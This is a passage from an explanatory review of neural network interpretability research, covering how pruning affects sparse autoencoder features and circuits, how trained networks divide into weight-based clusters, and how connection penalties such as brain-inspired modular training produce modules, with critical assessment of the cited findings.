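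*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods* (Ghosh and Batmanghelich, 2023) pruned a bird classifier and found that the most important concepts for many species changed as weights were removed. Accuracy also fell from 84.8% to 48% by the time 28% of the weights remained, so the new concepts may simply be those of a network that no longer classifies well.

### Using old interpretability tools on a pruned language model

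Companies prune language models to make them cheaper to run, often after researchers have studied the dense version. Existing interpretability tools may not work on the pruned version. The experiments below prune a model without retraining it, so they test whether explanations of the dense model still hold after pruning, not whether a sparse model is easier to explain.

In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) applied sparse autoencoders trained on dense models to pruned versions of the same models. They tested magnitude pruning and two methods that take the inputs into account. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, and SparseGPT also considers how the inputs vary together.

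Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.9 on an input that is usually about 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 on an input that is usually about 5. Magnitude pruning deletes the second weight, which changes the neuron's sum by 1. Wanda deletes the first, which changes it by only 0.09. For a whole layer with input x and a change ΔW in its weights, the average squared disturbance is

ε² = E‖ΔW x‖²

Gupte and colleagues prove a bound that can be written as

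√(error after pruning) ≤ √(error before pruning) + (1 + L)ε

Here the error is the autoencoder's mean squared error in reconstructing the activations, and L is the largest factor by which the autoencoder can magnify a change in its input. The bound guarantees that a small disturbance causes only a small loss of reconstruction accuracy, but it does not prove that a large one must do harm.

They tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model, after removing half of its weights. One test switches off ten autoencoder features linked to a spurious association, such as one between gender and profession, and measures how much of the association disappears. Another switches off the features for one class and checks whether the model gets worse at recognizing only that class. The table shows how much each score fell relative to the dense model.

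| Test | Layers | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a spurious association | Early | 34% | 13% | 22% |
| | Middle | 57% | 21% | 31% |
| | Late | 18% | 4% | 7% |
| Affecting only the chosen class | Early | 31% | 30% | 27% |
| | Middle | 79% | 28% | 39% |
| | Late | 83% | 24% | 20% |

Magnitude pruning did the most damage, as the theory predicts, but measures of overall reconstruction showed little of it. In the middle layers, a score for how well reconstructed activations preserve the model's predictions fell only from 0.989 to 0.964.

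Other results fit the theory less well. SparseGPT approximates ε² most closely, but Wanda did better on eight of the nine measures averaged over this model's layers. Gupte and colleagues also conclude that the middle layers are the most vulnerable, although these layers had the smallest local disturbance, and suggest that damage from earlier layers accumulates there. With magnitude pruning, the late layers did slightly worse than the middle ones on the second test, so the pattern depends on the method and the measure.

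The autoencoder may not need retraining after the model is carefully pruned. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to prune half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. They found that autoencoders trained on the dense models worked nearly as well on the pruned ones as autoencoders trained on them directly.

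Individual features can change after much lighter pruning. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) removed the smallest 16% of the weights in Gemma-2-2B's attention and MLP layers. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 6%, but only 38.6% of the active features kept a correlation above 0.9 with their original activations. Nearly all the rest fell between 0.5 and 0.9, so pruning distorted most features without destroying them.

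It is less clear which features survive pruning. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained separate autoencoders on dense and pruned models and matched their features. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. They suggest that rare features rely on more specialised weights. However, the comparisons appear to use autoencoders with the same random seed. Rare features receive fewer training updates, so they may match partly because neither copy moved far from its starting point. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features. Switching off a feature that survived pruning affected the output no more than switching off one that did not.

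Pruning can even reverse the effect of a known circuit. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, studied 26 attention heads that help GPT-2 complete sentences in which one named person gives something to another. The dense model preferred the right name 94.8% of the time. Removing 30% of the MLP neurons left all 26 heads in place, but accuracy fell to 17.7% because heads that normally copy the right name now attended to the wrong one. The reason for this shift is uncertain, because the paper's method removes the neurons with the smallest weights but its explanation refers to the loss of the largest. Perplexity rose from 11.5 to 74.6. Removing 30% of the attention heads at random raised it further, to 140.1, yet that model chose the right name more often, 36.4% of the time.

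## Dividing trained networks into clusters of neurons

Network dissection scores a network's activations without regard to its wiring. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper, Shlomi Hod and colleagues instead used only the trained weights to measure how well a network divides into structural modules, or clusters. There is fairly good evidence that clusters exist in some networks, but much weaker evidence that they do separate jobs.

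### Turning a network into a graph

A graph is a set of points joined by edges. Filan and colleagues turn an MLP into a graph by making each neuron a point and each connection an edge. The edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so −4 and 4 count the same. In a convolutional network, each point is a channel, and the weight of the edge between two channels is the L1 norm of the small grid of weights that links them.

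Let Aᵢⱼ be the weight of the edge between neurons i and j. The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges, dᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ. The volume of a group X, written vol(X), is the sum of its neurons' degrees. W(X, X̄) is the total weight of the edges that join X to the rest of the network. The normalised cut, or n-cut, of a division into k groups is

n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

A low n-cut means that the network divides well.

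Suppose neurons a and c in one layer feed neurons b and d in the next. The edges a–b and c–d have weight 4, the edge c–b has weight 1, and a and d are not connected to each other. The degrees of a, b, c and d are 4, 5, 5 and 4. If we split the network into {a, b} and {c, d}, only the edge c–b crosses the boundary. Each group has a volume of 9, so the n-cut is 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22. If we split it by layer into {a, c} and {b, d}, all three edges cross, and the n-cut is 9/9 + 9/9 = 2, the highest possible value for two groups.

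Without the division by volume, the best cut would often remove one weakly connected neuron. With it, a lone neuron adds 1 to the n-cut however weak its edges are, because all of them lead out of its group. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the share of a group's edge weight that leads out of the group, averaged over the groups. In the example, this share is one ninth for the natural split.

### Finding the clusters

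Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so the researchers used an approximation called spectral clustering. It starts from the normalised Laplacian,

L = I − D⁻¹A

where A is the matrix of edge weights, D has the degrees on its diagonal and I is the identity matrix. Each eigenvector of L assigns a number to every neuron. The weighted average of a neuron's neighbours is always the same multiple, 1 − λ, of the neuron's own number, where λ is the eigenvalue. When λ is small, strongly connected neurons have similar numbers.

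In the example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector gives every neuron the same number, so it doesn't divide them. The next eigenvalue is 0.2, and its eigenvector is a = 1, b = 0.8, c = −0.8 and d = −1. (For b, the average of the neighbours' numbers is (4 × 1 + 1 × −0.8)/5 = 0.64, which is 0.8 times b's own number.) The signs separate {a, b} from {c, d}, which is the natural split.

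To find k clusters, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each neuron k coordinates, and the standard k-means method groups neurons with nearby coordinates. Most of the experiments used 12 clusters.

### Comparing a network with shuffled copies

A network can have a low n-cut just because its weights are uneven or mostly zero. To account for this, Filan and colleagues made 50 copies of each trained network and randomly shuffled the weights within each layer. Each copy has the same weights as the original, including the zeros, in a different arrangement. The n-cut alone measures absolute clusterability, while relative clusterability depends on whether the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies.

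The four-neuron network is clusterable in the absolute sense, but its relative clusterability is unremarkable. There are twelve ways to arrange the weights 4, 4, 1 and 0 between two layers of two neurons. The best n-cut is 0.22 for four of these arrangements, including the original, and 1 for the other eight, so a random shuffle matches the original a third of the time.

### Pruning, dropout and penalties in small networks

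The main experiments used MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). After an initial period of training, the researchers pruned 90% of the weights while training continued. They also tried three common ways to reduce overfitting: dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training; an L1 penalty; and an L2 penalty on the squares of the weights. The table shows average n-cuts for five networks per condition on MNIST, where all the networks reached about 98% accuracy.

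| Training | Before pruning: network / shuffles | Below all 50 shuffles | After pruning: network / shuffles | Below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 / 10.17 | 5 of 5 | 8.88 / 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 / 10.30 | 5 of 5 | 8.35 / 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 / 6.50 | 0 of 5 | 10.06 / 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 9.64 / 9.39 | 1 of 5 | 8.34 / 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

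Pruning made the standard and dropout networks more clusterable, both absolutely and relative to their shuffled copies. But the clusters are still far from separate. An n-cut of 8.88 with 12 clusters means that, on average, 74% of a cluster's edge weight leads out of it, compared with about 77% in the shuffled copies. With dropout and pruning, the figure is 70%.

The L1 results fit poorly with the idea that sparsity leads to modules. Networks trained with the L1 penalty were much less clusterable than shuffled copies of themselves, so training did not arrange the weights into modules. The shuffled copies have very low n-cuts, probably because a few large weights scattered at random leave small groups of neurons almost disconnected.

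The researchers ran two further experiments to find the source of the clusterability in the other MLPs. In one, they trained networks on random images with random labels. Networks that failed to learn the labels were no more clusterable than their shuffles. When the dataset was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than every one of their shuffles. So the clusterability seems to come from learning, even if only memorisation, rather than from gradient descent itself.

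The other experiment shuffled only the nonzero weights of pruned networks and left the zeros in place. The resulting networks were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones, so the pattern of missing connections accounts for part of the effect. The trained networks were even more clusterable, so the sizes of the remaining weights also matter.

### Convolutional networks and paired images

Pruning did not have the same effect in small convolutional networks with three layers of 64 channels. On MNIST, it lowered the average n-cut from 10.69 to 10.46, but the average for the shuffled copies fell further, from 10.67 to 10.03. No pruned network was more clusterable than all its shuffles, regardless of the penalty. With an L2 penalty and no pruning, the n-cut was much lower than for the shuffles, at 8.05 against 10.25, but pruning reversed the difference.

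The researchers also trained VGG, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With both dropout and pruning, all five networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 6.34 against 7.98 for the shuffles. With pruning alone, none was, and the averages were 8.13 for the networks and 3.60 for the shuffles. Pruning alone did not produce relative clusterability in VGG, although it had seemed to strengthen it in the MLPs.

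The researchers also tested six unpruned ImageNet classifiers that others had trained. Five had lower n-cuts than all 100 of their shuffles, and the sixth, Inception-V3, had a lower n-cut than 99 of its shuffles. The difference was reliable but small, with n-cuts about 1% to 7% below the average for each network's shuffles. ResNet-50's n-cut, for example, was 4.125, which is 1.4% below its shuffles' average of 4.185.

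If clusters form because parts of a network work independently, tasks with independent parts should produce more of them. Filan and colleagues tested this with images of two narrowed digits side by side. In one version the digits matched and the network had to name them. In the other the digits were random and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could usefully process the halves separately before combining them. After pruning, the n-cut for the addition task was 0.72 below that of its shuffles, compared with 0.11 for matching digits. With clothing images, the gap between the two tasks was much smaller (0.41 against 0.35).

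The researchers made a related prediction about networks trained on a mixture of digits and images of vertical lines. They expected separate regions to handle the two kinds of image, giving these networks lower n-cuts than networks trained on either kind alone. The n-cuts instead fell between those of the digit-only and line-only networks.

### From "surprisingly modular" to "clusterable"

An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), made the bolder claim that gradient descent and pruning together select for modularity. The evidence came only from MLPs, each divided into four clusters and compared with 320 shuffles. All ten pruned networks trained on Fashion-MNIST were more clusterable than all their shuffles, as were seven of the ten trained on MNIST. On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, only one of the ten was more clusterable than all its shuffles,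 and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles. The paper nevertheless described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The 2021 paper replaced the word "modular" with "clusterable" and added the convolutional networks and the irregular results for L1 and L2. It concludes only that clusterability gives "hope that networks are also in some sense modular". Its appendix reports that, with two clusters instead of four or more, none of the 40 pruned MLPs was more clusterable than all of its shuffles. Dividing a network into only two clusters therefore misses structure that appears with more clusters.

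### Making networks more clusterable

Filan and colleagues tried two ways to encourage clusters, one of which was to penalise the eigenvalues of the Laplacian during training. Small eigenvalues imply that a good division exists. In the four-neuron example, the second eigenvalue is 0.2 and the best n-cut is 0.22. As long as no two eigenvalues coincide, they change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce them along with the ordinary loss.

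Different graphs can describe the same function. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights changes the graph's edges but leaves every output unchanged. Training could therefore lower the penalty by rescaling weights in this way, without reorganising the network. To prevent this, the researchers rescaled each hidden neuron's incoming weights to a fixed overall size.

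The paper tested the penalty on small MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, using digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93 without reducing accuracy, but only one network in ten had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled versions. With pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and seven networks in ten had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions, compared with four in ten without the penalty. Accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%, so errors rose by more than half, though the paper describes the loss as small.

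The other method changes only the starting weights. Each hidden neuron gets one of ten tags at random. Connections between neurons with different tags start at 0.6 times their usual strength, and those between neurons with the same tag start at 4.6 times. These factors keep the average size of the weights the same, since about one pair in ten shares a tag. In pruned MLPs on MNIST, this method gave an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffles. Accuracy was 98.3%, compared with 98.4% for the ordinary version. On average, less than half of a cluster's edge weight led out of it.

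So a network can be made much more clusterable with almost no loss in performance, at least on an easy task. But the starting weights had little effect in convolutional networks, where no pruned network was more clusterable than all of its shuffled versions. It is also unclear what the clusters in the MLPs do. The tags were random, so any link between a cluster and a part of the task would have to develop during training.

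### Whether clusters do distinct jobs

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether clusters have functions. They divided each cluster by layer and compared every piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They used three main tests:

- Importance is how much accuracy falls when they remove the group.
- Class specificity is how unevenly that damage falls on different classes. A group that recognises only cats should mostly affect cats.
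- Visual coherence is how strongly a single image can activate the whole group. The researchers generated the image by gradient descent, starting from noise or something similar, and adjusted it to raise the group's total activation.

The table gives the average result for clusters based on the weights of the whole network. A value of 1 means that a cluster scored the same as random groups, and 1.05 means that it scored about 10% higher.

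| Network | Importance | Class specificity | Visual coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | not tested |

In every network, more clusters than expected were unusually important compared with random groups, even where the typical cluster was not. Hod and colleagues count this as evidence of local specialisation, and suggest using their tests to pick out groups for closer study. That is a reasonable use, but the evidence is far from showing that the networks are made of parts with separate jobs. Clusters showed almost no sign of specialising in particular classes, and often did worse than random neurons when tested for it.

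Evidence for visual coherence is also weaker for clusters based on weights than for those based on activations. Grouping neurons in the CIFAR-10 network by how their activations varied together raised visual coherence to between 1.33 and 1.38. This is less surprising, since neurons that are active on the same images should be easier to activate together with one image.

The clearest example of clusters with a recognisable role comes from the task of adding two digits. Nearly all the clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, while random groups of neurons showed less preference. But the graph of weights includes the input pixels, so grouping first-layer neurons by their connections partly groups them by which part of the image their input comes from. A later paper from the same group, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper,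 Hod and colleagues, 2022), describes image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized", which is a stronger description than the measurements above support.

A cluster might also consist of neurons that duplicate one another. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found that dropout produced groups of near-copies, perhaps because a copy can replace a neuron that dropout has switched off. They had expected dropout to make networks less modular by spreading each function over many neurons. They suggest that the near-copies may explain why dropout raised clusterability in the earlier experiments. The effect was weaker in wider networks. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy does not account for all their results, since they also found important and coherent clusters in VGG networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty.

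Lange and colleagues raise a more basic problem: how to define a shared function. Two neurons activated by the same vertical stroke might affect different outputs, with one raising the score for "1" and the other lowering the score for "0". The researchers trained over 300 MLPs on MNIST and grouped the neurons in each layer using several measures of similarity. Some were based on the neurons' inputs, using the covariance of their activations or their sensitivity to each pixel. Others were based on the neurons' effects on the outputs or the loss.

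Clusters based on different input measures mostly agreed with one another, and so did clusters based on different output measures. But the input-based clusters agreed little with the output-based ones, even in wider and deeper networks, and training increased this agreement only slightly. So even if every neuron clearly belongs to a cluster under one definition of function, another reasonable definition may group it with different neurons. MNIST may be too simple a task to need separate modules, and the definitions might agree better in larger networks trained on more structured tasks.

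More recent work suggests that making clusters more separate does not necessarily make them specialise. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, found that ordinary trained networks form "highly enmeshed" clusters, and added a loss term that discourages interaction between clusters. They applied it to image classifiers and to small transformers trained on modular addition. The resulting clusters were no more specialised by task, but the networks had smaller circuits. Smaller circuits should be easier to interpret, even if a cluster has no simple description.

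### Clusters in language models

Grouping by raw weights is harder in a transformer, because its components communicate through the residual stream instead of through direct connections. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures how well the output of one component lines up with what another reads. If W is the matrix by which a component writes to the stream and R is the matrix by which a later one reads from it, their coupling is

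C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. C is zero if the later component reads nothing from the directions in which the earlier one writes. If the directions were random, C² would average 1/d, where d is the number of residual channels.

Wang applied this to the 144 attention heads of GPT-2. A head can read another's output through its queries, keys or values, which gives 28,512 possible links. He kept the 1,051 that were unusually strong for their type and the number of layers they spanned. A standard community-detection algorithm divided the resulting graph into five groups. One group, with 30 heads, contained all five of GPT-2's known induction heads. Induction heads help the model copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

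To test this group, Wang gave the model a sequence of random tokens followed by a repeat, and measured how much better it predicted the repeat. Replacing the output of all 30 heads with its average removed 94.7% of this improvement. Doing the same to random sets of heads, with the same number in each layer, removed a median of 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so the group included other heads that contribute to copying. The result held in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

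This is stronger evidence of function than the image classifiers provided, because a division based only on weights picked out heads that matter for a particular ability. But Wang ablated only this group, because its function was already known, so the experiment is not a double dissociation. In the larger models, the group could include more than half of the heads in a layer.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) come closer to a double dissociation, but they start from tasks instead of wiring. They studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of problems that differed in one detail and had different answers. They then used gradients to estimate how much swapping each MLP neuron's activation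 between the two problems would affect the answer, and kept the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect.

The important neurons overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Swapping the activations of one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The separation was clearest for language, where the figures were 20.4% and less than 0.5%. It was weaker for social reasoning, at 7.9% and 2.0%. In GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, the neurons for language were separate from the rest, but those for the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other.

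So large language models can have functional modules even though nothing in their training penalises connections. Han and colleagues did not measure how the neurons connect to one another, so we don't know whether these are also structural modules. The neurons for different domains mostly lie in the same middle and late layers, so dividing a model into larger blocks could miss them. This may be why *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) reaches a different conclusion. That study grouped the modules of language models into communities and found that types of skill were not localised in these communities the way they are in regions of the human brain.

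## Training networks to form modules by charging for connections

Ordinary training doesn't penalize connections. In brains, nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. Neuroscientists since Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899 have suggested that brains became modular as a side effect of limiting their wiring. If so, a penalty on connections might produce modules in artificial networks too. In small networks, such penalties separate the wiring into groups. Whether each group has its own function depends heavily on the task and on how much the groups can communicate.

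### Evolving networks with a wiring cost

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested the hypothesis with simulated evolution. Each network received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether both sides contained a target pattern. Networks had at most 14 hidden neurons, and each possible connection was either absent or had a weight of −2, −1, 1 or 2. A population of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations, with the better ones leaving more mutated copies.

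In one set of 50 runs, selection depended only on accuracy. In another, it also favoured networks with a low wiring cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Wiring cost counted only a quarter of the time, so accuracy mattered more.

The researchers measured modularity with a standard score, Q, which is the share of connections that lie inside groups minus the share expected from random wiring. The median Q was 0.42 with the wiring penalty and 0.18 without it. The left and right pixels ended up in different modules in 56% of the runs with the penalty and in none of the runs without it. Some direct evidence of function came from 39% of the runs with the penalty, in which the network contained one neuron that gave the correct answer for the left side and another that did so for the right.

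Penalizing connections did not reduce accuracy. The median network evolved with the penalty was 100% accurate, compared with 98% for selection on accuracy alone, perhaps because smaller networks have fewer parameters to get right. Networks evolved with the penalty also adapted faster when the task changed to detecting a pattern on either side, taking a median of 3 generations instead of 65.

Penalizing the number of connections, regardless of their length, had a similar effect. But both penalties can raise Q even when the task has no natural division. When the networks had to detect whether any four pixels were on, which requires combining all eight, the wiring penalty still made them more modular, though less so than on the divisible task. A high Q is therefore weak evidence that modules do separate jobs.

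Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that a connection cost also produced hierarchically organised modules. In other systems, modularity may come before low-cost wiring. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) describes recurrent networks that first settled on a level of modularity and then evolved the lowest-cost wiring at that level.

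It is unclear whether these results apply to networks that learn. Clune and colleagues mention an earlier study in which penalising long connections made learning networks more modular, but later work with other learning algorithms did not replicate this finding.

### Brain-inspired modular training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, adapted the idea to gradient descent. Neurons in an ordinary network have no position. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the output or the usual penalties. Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) gives each neuron a position and penalizes long connections. It has three steps.

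**Placing the neurons.** Each layer is a row, and a neuron's position x runs from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. Neighbouring rows are a distance y apart. A connection between neurons at x and x′ has the length

d = A|x − x′| + y

where A sets how much sideways distance matters.

**Charging for length.** Training minimises

ℓ = ℓ_pred + λ(Σ d|w| + y Σ |b|)

where ℓ_pred is the ordinary loss, the first sum covers all weights w and the second covers all biases b. If A is zero, every connection has the same length and the formula reduces to an L1 penalty.

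With A = 2 and y = 0.1, a connection that spans a tenth of the row has length 0.3, and one that spans nine tenths has length 1.9. In the simple case from the first section, an L1 penalty moves a weight toward zero by λ. Here it moves the weight by λd, where d is the connection's length. With λ = 0.1, a weight that the loss alone would set at 0.15 becomes 0.12 on the short connection and zero on the long one.

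**Swapping neurons.** Two neurons with a useful connection may start at opposite ends of their rows, and gradient descent cannot move them. Every 200 steps, the algorithm therefore picks the neurons with the largest total weight in each layer and swaps each one with whichever neuron in the same layer reduces the wiring cost most. The swap leaves the network's function unchanged but shortens useful connections, so the penalty is less likely to remove them.

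An L1 penalty alone is the same for a weight that joins two groups of neurons as for an equally large weight inside one group, so it does not push the network toward separate groups. This fits the results in the previous section, where MLPs trained with L1 were less clusterable than shuffled copies of themselves.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a network that had to compute x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network without visible modules. BIMT gave two parallel modules, and its test loss was lower than with L1 alone, though slightly higher than with no penalty. But Clune and colleagues got modules by penalizing only the number of connections, so penalizing their length may not always be necessary.

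The researchers judged modularity in these networks by looking at diagrams that show every weight as a line whose thickness depends on the weight's size. Small weights are invisible in these diagrams, so a network that looks sparse may still have many nonzero weights.

### Reading the diagrams

In the clearest example, a network with four inputs had to compute two unrelated formulas:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄)

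y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

BIMT produced two separate subnetworks, one for each formula. Another network had to compute the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), and one of its layers had a single active neuron. In this case, the researchers checked their visual interpretation of the network by plotting the neuron's activation against the sum of squares under the root, and the activation closely followed that sum.

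The table shows what BIMT cost on six of the eight tasks. On the other two, accuracy was 100% with and without it.

| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated formulas | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Three sums of squares | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance formula | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Regression by a small transformer | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
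| Modular addition | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The paper describes the drop in performance as "no or modest", but on the distance formula the loss rose about elevenfold. The loss is a mean squared error, so the typical error rose from about 0.01 to 0.04, on outputs that can be as large as 2.8. That is small enough to see the formula's structure but too large for work that needs precise values. On MNIST, the number of mistakes rose by a third.

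In the modular addition task, the network adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59. The trained network had three parallel modules, and removing them one at a time lowered accuracy from 100% to 15.25%, 29.33% and 33.67%. Each module probably supplies partial evidence that the output combines, so none is much use without the others, even though they are separate in the diagram. Liu and colleagues instead compare the modules to majority voting that corrects errors. But if each module could usually find the answer alone, the other two would still agree after one was removed, and accuracy would hardly fall.

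Changing the starting weights by random amounts of about one millionth gave a noticeably different trained network, although the modules stayed in mostly the same positions.

A diagram can suggest too simple an explanation, as in a task about reorderings of four objects. Each of the 24 possible reorderings can be written as a 3 × 3 matrix, which has nine entries. BIMT left exactly nine active neurons in the layer that represents the reorderings, which the paper presents as agreeing with the theory. One neuron had a clear meaning, separating even reorderings from odd ones. But when the researchers tested whether the nine neurons were a linear transformation of the matrices, the best fit left 56% of the neurons' squared activation unexplained.

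All of these networks were small enough to train on a laptop processor in at most two hours. Liu and colleagues call the tasks "small-scale toy problems" and leave open whether the method works on larger ones.

### Whether the modules help with analysis

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested BIMT with an automated search for circuits. Nainani trained MNIST classifiers in five ways and looked for the neurons that detect closed loops, which an 8 has and a 3 does not. The search copied activations one at a time from the network's run on an 8 into its run on a 3, and kept the neurons that brought the output closest to the output for the 8. A second search looked for neurons that detect straight lines, using pairs such as 4 and 9.

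The table gives the average gap between the circuit's outputs and the full network's, along with the time the search took.

| Training | Loops: gap | Loops: time | Lines: gap | Lines: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 95.4 s | 7.12 | 86.5 s |
| L1 only | 2.34 | 94.3 s | 1.38 | 86.1 s |
| BIMT | 1.27 | 93.8 s | 1.33 | 84.5 s |

Most of the improvement over the unpenalised network came from L1. BIMT did better than L1 on loops, but the two were indistinguishable on lines. BIMT's circuits were also smaller, leaving out about 98.5% of the connections compared with 95.5% for L1. The search was only about 2% faster, though Nainani concludes that BIMT makes circuit discovery significantly more efficient. The swaps increased the memory needed for training by about half. The experiment did not establish that the circuits detect loops, since an 8 differs from a 3 in other ways.

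*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) applied BIMT to recurrent networks with 400 hidden neurons on a square grid. The networks learned 20 tasks modelled on experiments with animals. The researchers grouped neurons by the tasks in which their activity varied most, and measured how close together each group's members were. The groups were far more compact than in 10,000 random rearrangements of the neurons when the networks were trained with BIMT, but not when they were trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty.

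This test measures what was previously judged by eye, but it is biased towards BIMT. Neuron positions are arbitrary in the other networks, so nothing in training pushed their groups to be compact. A harder test would rearrange those networks' neurons after training to shorten the wiring before comparing them with BIMT. The researchers also did not ablate the groups. BIMT gave a better trade-off between error and sparsity than L1 when the neurons were on the grid, and about the same trade-off when they were in a line, including on a harder set of 84 tasks.

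The most direct evidence that such modules have functions comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained agents to move around small grids. In two tasks, one on a flat grid and one in three dimensions, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. In the third, it had to go to the correct one of two keys. The networks that chose the moves had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

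The method is close to BIMT but replaces the L1 penalty with a logarithmic one. The L1 penalty is the same for two weights of 1 as for one weight of 2. A penalty of log(1 + |w|) is 1.39 for the two weights and 1.10 for the single weight, so it favours fewer connections more strongly. An algorithm then divided the network into modules based on its connections and the correlations between its neurons' activations.

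The modules mostly matched directions of movement. In an example from the key task, setting all the weights in one module to −50 reduced moves up and down by 95%. In a three-dimensional example, disabling a module reduced moves forwards and backwards by 83%. These reductions are partly unsurprising, because large negative weights leading to the output for a move will suppress that move whatever the rest of the module does. A more informative result is that disabling a module in the obstacle tasks did not increase the proportion of moves that ended in failure, so the remaining modules could apparently still produce sensible moves.

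At the point where modules emerged, the success rate fell by 11.4% and 12.5% on the two obstacle tasks, but by only 0.8% on the key task. The final networks had at least about 90% fewer parameters. The tasks were unusually easy to divide, since the inputs were coordinates and the outputs were moves along the same axes.

Soligo and colleagues also trained an agent to play the video game Pong. The network formed one module rather than several, but its diagram showed that it depended strongly on the opponent's position, so the agent would play badly against an opponent that behaved differently. The researchers removed that input and retrained the agent, and its performance fell only slightly. Sparse wiring thus helped them identify and fix a problem, although other researchers had already found the same flaw, and no study tested whether people find such flaws more easily with the diagram.

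### Imposed modules that do not specialise

These methods let modules emerge during training. A designer can also impose modules from the start to test whether structure alone leads to separate functions, as Béna and Goodman did in the two-digit experiment described in the first section.

Their modules were fully connected inside, with a fraction p of the possible connections between them. The share of connections that lie inside a module is then 1/(1 + p), and random wiring would put half there, so

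Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every connection is present and approaches 0.5 when none joins the modules.

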